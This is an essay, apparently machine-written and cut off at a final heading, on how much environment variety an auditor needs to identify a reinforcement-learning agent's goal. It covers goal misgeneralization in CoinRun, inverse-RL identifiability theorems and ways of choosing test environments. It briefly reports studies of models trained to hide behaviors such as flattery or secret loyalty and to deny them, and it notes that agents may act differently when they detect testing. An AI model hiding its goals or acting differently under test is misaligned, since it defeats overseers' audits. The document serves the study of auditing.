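# How much environment diversity makes an agent's internal goals identifiable

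## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward for results its developers want. A high total reward shows that the agent behaves well where it trained, but not which goal it has learned to pursue. The standard example is CoinRun, an arcade-style game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives its reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. On levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent mostly ran past it to the far wall.

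How much must environments vary before an auditor can tell two such goals apart? An auditor here is anyone who has to vouch for a trained agent. The question matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal is worse to release than an incompetent one. As Langosco and colleagues point out, the capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the incompetent one risks only accidents. The auditor can look for the goal in the agent's behavior or inside its neural network, the adjustable numbers that turn observations into actions.

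### Environments, policies and goals

An environment is a setting with states, actions and rules for how actions change states. Each CoinRun level is an environment, and moving the coin or adding an enemy makes a different one. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. The term has two easily confused uses. Developers write a reward function to train an agent. An observer may also posit one to describe what a trained agent pursues, and inferring it from the agent's behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning.

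A latent variable is a quantity that someone does not observe directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the term relative to an observer, so a variable can be latent for one person and not for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but not for Johann Galle once he saw it through a telescope in 1846. For an auditor, some latent variables are in the world, such as the contents of a closed chest, and others are inside the agent's network, where one number among thousands may track where the coin is.

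"Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behavior in training as the intended one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new environments but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. An agent that falls into a pit because the scenery has changed doesn't count, because it has lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through a new environment: that the agent is optimizing some reward function, or that it is a "device", a fixed policy that optimizes nothing. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the first explanation fits better.

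A distinguishing environment is one in which two candidate goals call for different behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" call for the same behavior. A maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors would distinguish the two goals. The red objects matter because, with blue doors alone, an agent that seeks red things would wander, and an auditor could mistake the wrong goal for a lack of skill.

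Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a stricter definition designed for training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level can never penalize a policy that is optimal for the proxy. The definition is deliberately one-directional, since a policy that is optimal for the true goal need not be optimal for the proxy. For example, suppose a mouse should find cheese but may have learned to run to a corner, and the cheese is on the only path to that corner. A corner-seeking mouse collects the cheese on its way, so training has nothing to correct. But a mouse that stops at the cheese reveals its goal to an observer, so a level that is useless for training can still be informative in an audit.

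Friedl and colleagues use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment. They prove that in such cases, a training method that does not favor some capable agents over others may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal.

### What "identifiable" means

A goal is identifiable if the available evidence fixes it, given stated assumptions, up to differences declared not to matter. The words "up to" carry a good deal of weight. Suppose an agent gets 10 for a coin and loses 1 for each second it takes. Double every reward, to 20 and 2, and the total for every possible plan doubles too. The best plan is still the best plan, in this environment and in all others, so no choice the agent makes can reveal which version it has. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,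 compare the difference to counting in dollars or cents. In their setting, where the agent's task never ends, adding the same constant to every state changes nothing either: rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states are one goal in two notations. (If the agent could end the task, a constant bonus per step might make it worth lingering.)

Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which is harmless and which no experiment can remove, from the kind that arises when the observed behavior happens to be optimal under two different goals. Observing the agent in a new environment can resolve the second kind.

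*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines "up to" precisely. A source of data determines a reward function up to a set of transformations when those transformations, and no others, leave the data unchanged. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same decision. An auditor doesn't need to know the scale of an agent's rewards, but does need to know whether the agent's goal is the coin or the wall.

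The assumptions about how the agent chooses matter as much as the data. Skalse and colleagues also analyze an agent that chooses with a particular kind of noise, picking better options more often but not always. If the auditor knows the noise level, they can detect a doubling of the rewards. Under the paper's formula, with the noise parameter set to 1, an agent choosing once between options worth 1 and 0 takes the better one about 73% of the time, and about 88% of the time if the rewards are doubled. If the auditor does not know the noise level, they again cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because an agent with doubled rewards and a correspondingly higher noise level behaves identically.

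### Training variety, test variety and the auditor's access

Training variety is variation among the environments an agent trains on, and it shapes which goal the agent acquires. Test variety is variation among the environments in which an auditor observes the trained agent, and it reveals the goal without changing it. The same level can serve either purpose. Training on a level with the coin in the middle pushes the agent to pursue the coin, while running the trained agent on that level only shows the auditor which way it goes. Proving that some number of environments is enough to infer a goal therefore doesn't prove that training on them would have instilled the right one.

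Training environments can vary in some features and not in others, so more variety is not always better. Every CoinRun training level had a different layout, but the feature that separated the two goals never varied. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because without it agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and have no robust skill they could use to pursue a wrong goal.

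What an auditor can conclude depends on what the auditor can get at. Three cases recur in the research:

- A record of the agent's behavior in its training environments. If two goals are ambiguous there, a longer record does not help.
- The agent's behavior in environments that the auditor picks. This is close to what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as black-box access: designing inputs, running the system on them and analyzing the outputs.
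- The network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action. The same paper counts these under grey-box access, which is partial, or white-box access, which adds the network's weights and the ability to retrain it.

Documents and training data also help. An auditor who knows which environments the agent trained on can work out which candidate goals could not be distinguished in those environments, and build tests to tell those goals apart.

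Giving an auditor more access to a model does not necessarily improve the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. They then had an automated investigator try to identify each model's behavior. It named the right one in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a tool that had a second model write many different text openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of targets, and made almost no difference on models that had learned their behavior from demonstrations. Varied prompts therefore helped this investigator more than access to activations did, but it ran on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, and a habit of flattery is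 easier to find than a goal.

### Two small calculations

Suppose 0.1% of the levels a game can generate are distinguishing, and an auditor watches the agent on 1,000 levels drawn at random. The probability that none of them is distinguishing is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, and in that case the recordings contain no evidence on the question. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 levels. An auditor who can build a level with the coin in the middle may need only that level.

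Rarity hurts training in a different way. In a run over ten million levels, the agent will meet about 10,000 distinguishing ones, but they barely affect its average score. If the total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that shortfall, some policy that fully pursues the proxy still scores within the shortfall. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find such a policy.

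An auditor who can choose the tests and starts with 1,000 candidate goals needs at least ten tests if each has two possible outcomes. Nine tests can produce at most $2^9 = 512$ different patterns of results, too few for every candidate to have its own, while ten can produce 1,024. Ten tests are enough only if each one halves the list, or nearly, leaving 500 candidates, then 250, then 125, and so on down to one. If each test rules out only one candidate, the auditor could need 999.

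Ten is the minimum number of tests when each test has two outcomes and the agent never errs. If the auditor sees the agent's whole policy in an environment, one test can have far more than two outcomes and rule out more than half of the candidate goals. If the agent sometimes errs, the auditor has to repeat tests. The list of candidates also has to contain the true goal, and narrowing the list can't check that it does. In CoinRun, "go to the tall wall" fits much of the same behavior as "go right", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "go right". An auditor who had never thought of the wall could have narrowed the list to a single wrong goal.

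### Goals in behavior and variables in the network

Even if the auditor ends up with one reward function that fits everything the agent does, that function describes behavior and need not correspond to anything in the network. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the behavioral objective, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, from the mesa-objective, which is the criterion a network uses in its own search over possible actions or plans, if it runs one. Their example of a system that runs no search is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle. A reward function that gives 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else still fits it perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of an internal goal, though the evidence is stronger if the reward function is simple and continues to predict what the agent does in new environments.

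Conversely, starting from an agent's internals can lead to wrong predictions about its behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. They found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that track the cheese's position. By changing a single activation, they could often send the agent to a location they chose. But without this intervention, the agent sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The channels influence the agent's moves, but someone who found only these channels and took them for the goal would predict the wrong destination in those mazes.

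Mini and colleagues conclude that this agent pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it follows. There may therefore be no single goal to find. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a "kludge" of motives, for instance one for each kind of reward function in training, can earn as much reward as a single overarching aim. A stray preference can also be hard to tell from a mistake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a grid containing a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. This could reflect a weak second goal or a distraction, and the counts alone don't show which.

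Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue in part that one can describe a goal in any degree of detail. A player's goal might be to win the match, or to win it in under some number of minutes, and one can always add another condition. The auditor can partly answer this with the phrase "up to", by declaring which differences matter for safety and testing for those. But the auditor chooses those differences, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

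An agent's behavior may also be too erratic to express any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that changed from run to run (variance). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. A reward function fitted to one such failure would mostly describe noise. The frontier models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer evidence points partly the other way. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly, while models with narrow extra training often do. Both findings can hold, because it is easier to answer a question consistently than to fail consistently on a long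 task. The second finding is a problem for audit research, though, because auditors often practice on models with this kind of narrow training.

Behavioral tests can still identify a goal in principle. According to Arghal and colleagues, this requires full observability, an agent that maximizes its reward function optimally, perfect generalization to new environments, and an observer who can freely design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

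## Recovering a reward function from behavior in several environments

The main theorems on inferring goals from behavior assume conditions that favor the auditor. The environments have finitely many states and actions, the auditor knows how actions change states, and in most of the theorems the auditor also knows how often the agent takes each action in every state. Ambiguity that remains under these conditions will also remain in a real audit of behavior, where the auditor has less evidence.

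### Why one environment is not enough

Consider an agent that always takes a best action. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit its behavior in one environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh restate the result as an inequality that must hold for every action $a$:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, and $P_a$ and $P_\pi$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$ and under the agent's policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected total discounted reward from each state, so the inequality means that the agent could not do better by switching to another action. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the inequality becomes $0 \ge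 0$. The hypothesis that the agent wants nothing is therefore consistent with any behavior in any environment, and observing the agent in more environments cannot rule it out.

An agent's behavior reveals more about its reward when its choices vary. Many later theorems assume an entropy-regularized agent, which maximizes its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The entropy term favors spreading choices evenly, so the agent takes every action some of the time, but takes better actions more often. With zero reward it would take all actions equally often, so any bias in its choices rules out zero reward.

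One environment still leaves a lot open, and in 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. Let $V(s)$ be the total the agent can expect from state $s$, bonus included, and let $T(s'|s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Taking action $a$ is then worth

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

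The policy that best trades reward against the bonus takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, and the value of the state is $V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Together these give $\pi(a|s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms, substituting for $Q$ and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

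The auditor knows everything on the right except $V$, and any function $v$ can replace it. Computing $r$ from the formula with $v$ and substituting it into the definition of $Q$ gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, $\lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ equals $v(s)$. So $v$ is the value function for that reward, and the observed policy is optimal for it. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides 300 independent numbers, since the last probability in each state follows from the other three, and the missing 100 are the values of $v$.

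Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. At each step it can stay or switch rooms, and it does each half the time in either room. Two different rewards could explain this behavior. The first is zero everywhere. The second gives −9 for going from A to B, 1 for each step spent staying in B, 10 for going back to A, and 0 for staying in A. Every plan breaks even under the second reward, so the agent still chooses at random. The 10 for returning one step later is worth 9 on entry, which cancels the −9, and the 1 for each step in B makes up for returning later. Now suppose the door from A to B jams half the time, and the second reward gives −9 for each attempt, whether or not the agent gets through. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent with the second reward tries the door about 2% of the time, while an agent with zero reward still tries it half the time.

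### What an unrestricted experimenter can learn

Amin and Singh distinguish experimental uncertainty about a reward function, which a new environment can resolve, from representational uncertainty, which no experiment can remove. They put the zero reward in the second category. The zero reward matters more than a change of units, because an agent that wants nothing may do anything in the future. But an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal, so a method that always recognized indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents with goals. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only on agents that have goals.

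They illustrate experimental uncertainty with an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest route to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also care somewhat about a square y that lies on some of the shortest routes. If it goes to y in a maze where y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it does value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to recover a reward function. Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always chooses optimally. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or cross to the partner state, which shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so with 100 states, seven experiments find the best state and seven more find the worst. In every other state, the experimenter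 then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches between the two options determines the reward of that state. A binary search over $\alpha$, run in all states at once, finds every reward to within 1% of the range in seven more experiments. The total is about 21 environments for 100 states and 35 for 10,000. The number grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and accuracy $\epsilon$.

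The total is so low because the agent's choice in each state of an environment gives separate information about its reward function. This requires the experimenter to be able to send the agent from any state to any other with any probability, which isn't possible by moving walls in a maze. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest always picking the one that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the remaining reward functions. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested it on 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate they could get from any single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

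### Two environments and the rank condition

If the agent is entropy-regularized, two environments can be enough. Suppose it has the same reward in both. The formula for $r$ then holds in each, with a different value function, and setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward:

$$\big(v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \bar v_1(s,a)\big) - \big(v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \bar v_2(s,a)\big) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}.$$

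Here $\bar v_1(s,a)$ is the average of $v_1$ over the states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$ in the first environment, weighted by that environment's transition probabilities $T_1$, and $\bar v_2(s,a)$ is the same for the second. There is one such equation for each state and action, so with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions the auditor has $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, these equations fix the reward up to an added constant. Their definition of "enough" is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly. They stack the coefficients into one matrix,

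$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix},$$

and prove that the auditor can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations, is $2|S| - 1$. The rank can't reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior.

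The only information about the agent in the matrix is its discount factors, so an auditor can test a planned pair of environments before running the agent in either.

Variation that affects all the transitions passes this test easily. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 runs with randomly generated transitions over 18 states. Changing the chance that a move goes astray from 0.4 to 0.2 on a 10×10 grid was also enough.

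### How much has to differ

More local changes can fail. Suppose the discount factor is the same in both environments and one action, such as waiting, works identically in both. Two rewards are rivals if they produce the same behavior in both environments, and the differences between rivals correspond to the solutions of the equations with zero on the right-hand side. For the unchanged action, with transition matrix $T_0$, those equations are $(I - \gamma T_0)(v_1 - v_2) = 0$. The matrix $I - \gamma T_0$ is invertible when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $v_1 = v_2$. Call this common function $v$. For every other action the equations then reduce to

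$$\sum_{s'} \big(T_1(s'|s,a) - T_2(s'|s,a)\big)\,v(s') = 0.$$

Where an action works the same way in both environments, this equation becomes $0 = 0$ and rules out nothing. Each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ adds one linear constraint on $v$. Constant functions always satisfy these constraints, because the outcome probabilities for each pair sum to 1. To rule out all other functions, the auditor needs at least $|S| - 1$ independent changes.

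In the two-room example, changing one row is enough. Going from A always led to B before the door jammed, but now leads to A or B with probability one half each. This change requires $v(A) = v(B)$, so $v$ must be constant, which rules out the agent with the entry fee.

In a version with a third room, C, the second environment again changes one row, so that an action that used to lead to B now leads to C half the time. This change requires $v(B) = v(C)$ but leaves $v(A)$ free. For any number $t$, the auditor can add $t$ to the reward of every action taken in A and subtract $0.9t$ times the probability that an action leads to A. All these rewards produce the same behavior in both environments, but they produce different behavior in a third environment that changes the chance of reaching A.

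Suppose an agent in a maze can move in four directions or wait, and stays put if it walks into a wall. Opening a wall between two neighboring squares adds only one constraint, that $v$ is equal on both, because the moves in the two directions give the same equation. The reward is therefore identifiable only if the walls that differ between the mazes link all the squares together. On a 10×10 grid, at least 99 of the 180 inner walls must differ. Two random mazes, with each wall present half the time, fail to identify the reward in at least 68% of cases. Each of the four corner squares has only two inner walls, and there is a 25% chance that both are the same in the two mazes, which leaves that corner unlinked. Ten random mazes would almost always be enough, provided the auditor can place the agent on every square.

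### Where variety cannot help, and where less is enough

Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments an auditor observes the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, which the agent's actions do not affect. An agent may love sunshine, but if it cannot influence the weather, this preference does not change its behavior. The ambiguity is harmless until the agent gains such influence, and then the auditor has no evidence of how the agent will use it.

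Predicting behavior in one new environment requires less information than recovering the whole reward. If watching the agent in a third environment would add no information about the reward, every reward that fits the first two also yields optimal behavior in the third. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition and test it on a 400-state model of a firm's investment, in which productivity varies beyond the firm's control. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, the firm's behavior in two versions of the model, with shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict its behavior with shocks of size 0.6.

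Prior knowledge about the reward can substitute for variety in the environments. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, capital and investment), they recovered it exactly, including the constant that usually remains unknown. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which a single environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state. Any one of the mazes above meets these conditions if all its squares connect. But an auditor who assumed a state-only reward would never have considered the reward of the agent with the entry fee, because that reward depends on which action the agent takes.

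A deadline also helps identify the reward. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout. With one step left, the agent's choices depend only on the immediate reward, so they give direct evidence of it. In a 5×5 grid with 15 steps, behavior in one environment was enough to identify the reward up to a constant. It was no longer enough when the researchers removed every chance of staying on the same square. Every step then moves the agent between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, so a bonus for black squares never affects its choices.

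### Measuring diversity and choosing environments

A rank condition either holds or fails, but an auditor also wants to know how close a set of observations comes to failing it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proposes a measure for an experimenter who cannot alter the environment but can offer the agent extra rewards of known size. It uses a table in which each row lists the share of discounted time one policy spends in each state, leaving out one reference state, minus the average over all policies. The "spread" is the table's smallest singular value, which measures how much the policies differ along the direction in which they differ least.

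Suppose an agent in a hall can stay there or pull one of two levers, each of which sends it permanently to room A or room B. If both levers lead to each room with equal probability, the spread is zero, and no offer of extra reward will show which room the agent prefers. If one lever leads to A 60% of the time and the other leads to B 60% of the time, the spread is 0.2. If those probabilities are 51%, it is 0.02. Amin and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward by a quantity inversely proportional to the spread, which is $5\epsilon$ for a spread of 0.2 and $50\epsilon$ for 0.02. The number of offers needed grows only logarithmically as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so in theory the experimenter can compensate for a small spread, but not for a zero spread. However, a trained network usually has no input for an offer of extra reward, whereas a person can respond to an offer of extra pay. For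 an auditor, the spread is therefore mainly useful as a warning that an environment may hide some of the agent's preferences.

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner who cannot choose the tasks, must predict what the demonstrator would do in each, and sees the right answer after every serious mistake. Whatever the tasks are, the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values. The learner may still not know the reward, because if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the answer and learn nothing more. A long run of correct predictions about an agent is therefore weak evidence that the auditor has found the agent's goal, unless the tasks kept changing in relevant ways.

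In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) asked what remains ambiguous about a reward after unlimited feedback in one environment. They allow demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, corrections and emergency stops, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Feedback in an environment can reveal the weights only along directions in which the possible courses of action there differ. If every route through the first environment crosses the same stretch of gravel at the same moment, no feedback there can reveal the weight on gravel. The proof adds a multiple of such an unrevealed direction to the true weights. The feedback in the first environment stays the same, but a large enough multiple reverses some comparison in a second environment where the amount of gravel varies. The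 theorem shows that the reward is ambiguous, but this does not always imply wrong behavior, because reversing a comparison between two poor routes need not change the best route.

The ambiguity also depends on which environment the teacher starts with. Larian and colleagues give a pair of small grids in which what is learned in the first applies to the second, but not the reverse. Across 200 random 2×3 layouts, the remaining range of possible rewards varied from narrow to wide.

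The experiments compare two ways of teaching a reward with the same number of pieces of feedback. One spreads the feedback at random over the training environments. The other first picks environments that together expose every available constraint on the reward, then picks feedback within them. Both were tested in ten held-out environments by measuring regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. In the grid worlds, the selective method had zero regret with every type of feedback, while random teaching had substantially more. In mazes with lava, the selective method's regret was close to zero. The selective method also used fewer environments, for example 4.3 on average against 5.2 when teaching by demonstration in the grid worlds, so the gain came from choosing better environments. Emergency stops were the weakest feedback. With them, the selective method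 used 12 environments on average in the lava mazes, and the published maps for that case still show some regret.

Unlike a teacher, an auditor doesn't already know the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment where the remaining uncertainty matters most for behavior. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues prove that after this initial phase, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error can remain from parts of the reward that no environment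 in the set revealed, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

Actively choosing among training environments, rather than taking turns through them, helps more when some of them are close to duplicates. Villin and colleagues tested inferred rewards in 1,000 unseen environments with 20 states each, after 100 demonstrations, and recorded the worst loss (multiplied by 100). When the ten training environments all differed strongly, the loss was 2.86 for active choice without a warm-up, 3.15 for taking turns and 18.18 for learning from a single environment. When some of the ten were close to duplicates, the loss was 12.63 for active choice, 19.59 for taking turns and 24.36 for a single environment.

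In a separate test with 100 small mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that no other square attracted it. An auditor could likewise put the presumed goal out of reach and see whether the agent still heads for a particular place.

### When the assumptions fail

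All of these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. The equations can partly check this. With 100 squares and 5 actions, two environments give 500 equations, of which at most 199 are independent, so a single reward can fit both only if the observed policies satisfy at least 301 further conditions. If they don't, some assumption is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. The maze agent of Mini and colleagues, which went for the cheese or the corner depending on the layout, would probably fail this check, and an agent that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested might fail too. An auditor could keep the assumption by letting the reward depend on the layout, but then observations in one maze would carry no information about the reward in another.

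The two environments must also have the same states. Two CoinRun levels have different states, so an auditor would have to describe the reward using features that occur in both, such as touching the coin or reaching the right-hand wall. This works only if the auditor has included the true goal among those features.

Another assumption is that the auditor knows how actions change states. Rank is sensitive to small errors, so noise in the estimates can make two identical environments seem to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. For four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix must be more than about 2.5 times the error in the transition matrices. An auditor who runs the agent in a simulator can read the exact transitions, which someone studying people or animals cannot do. The agent's own beliefs about the transitions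 may still be wrong.

The discount factor is harder to infer from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that under any of the standard models of choice, assuming the wrong discount factor or transitions can yield a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. For example, suppose an agent values item A at 1 and item B at 1.5. A is at hand, B is five steps away, and the agent's discount factor is 0.8. An auditor can infer from the agent's choices that B is currently worth $1.5 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.49$ to it. If the auditor assumes a discount factor of 0.9, they divide by $0.9^5$, get 0.83 for B, and wrongly conclude that the agent would choose A if both were at hand. Skalse and Abate note that small errors in the discount factor will presumably do less damage, but their theorem covers only exact agreement between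 optimal policies.

The assumption about how reward produces choices is the most fragile. According to Skalse and Abate, the model of a perfectly optimal agent fails if the agent departs from it at all. The Boltzmann model, in which the agent takes better actions exponentially more often, still recovers the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But that guarantee covers only the environment in which the auditor watched the agent, and an auditor wants to predict behavior in new ones. The entropy-regularized model behind the rank condition preserves the full ranking of policies only if the auditor's sole mistake is the size of $\lambda$.

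A habit can be mistaken for a reward. Suppose an agent has no goals but presses the left button 60% of the time in every environment. Under the entropy-regularized model, this looks like an extra reward of $\lambda \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4\lambda$ for pressing left. That reward fits the behavior perfectly in every environment where both buttons are always available, so adding more such environments can't reveal the mistake. But it also implies that the agent will go out of its way to reach a place with a left button, which the agent has no reason to do if pressing left is only a habit.

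How much such errors matter depends on what the auditor wants to know. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model of choice can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues, however, find that an imperfect demonstrator adds error only in proportion to how suboptimal it is. The two results use different measures of error. Villin and colleagues count the reward lost by acting on the estimate, which can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about a part of the reward that hardly affects behavior in the environments they consider. Their result is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who wants to predict the agent in similar environments, but not for one who wants to know what the agent would do with options it has never had, because its choices among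 those options may depend on the part of the reward that the estimate gets wrong.

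## When the agent's beliefs are unknown as well as its goal

The theorems on recovering a reward function assume that the auditor knows what the agent believes about its environment, and they usually assume that these beliefs are correct. A trained agent may be wrong about its environment, and a false belief can lead to the same choices as an unintended goal.

### A false belief or a different goal

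Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 80% of patients if a hidden factor is present and 20% if it is not. Treatment B cures 50% either way. The auditor varies the probability $p$ that the factor is present, tells the agent the value of $p$, and looks for the value where the agent switches from B to A. An agent that knows the cure rates and cares only about cures switches at $p = 0.5$, where $0.2 + 0.6p = 0.5$.

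This agent switches at 0.75. One explanation is that it wrongly believes A cures only 60% of patients who have the factor, since $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.5$. Another is that it knows the true rates but has a preference for B worth 0.15 of a cure, since $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.15$. Accurate information would correct the agent's behavior only if the first explanation is true.

A second environment separates the two explanations. If B cures only 40% of patients, the agent with the false belief switches at 0.50 and the agent with the liking at about 0.58. But this works only because each explanation had one free parameter. It fails if the agent may also be wrong about patients without the factor. Suppose an agent believes A cures 75% with the factor and 35% without it, and also has the liking for B. If B's cure rate is $b$, the agent switches when $0.35 + 0.4p = b + 0.15$. Subtracting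 0.15 from both sides gives $0.2 + 0.4p = b$, which is the condition for an agent that believes 60% and 20% and has no liking for B. The two agents switch at the same point whatever $b$ is, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by varying B's cure rate.

The auditor could instead separate the two agents by fixing both cure rates, say at 60% for A and 50% for B, and telling each agent what they are. Beliefs about the hidden factor then no longer matter. The agent with the liking chooses B, because $0.50 + 0.15$ is more than 0.60, and the other chooses A. But the auditor now has to assume that the agent believes the stated rates and weighs them correctly.

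### Why any goal can fit the behavior

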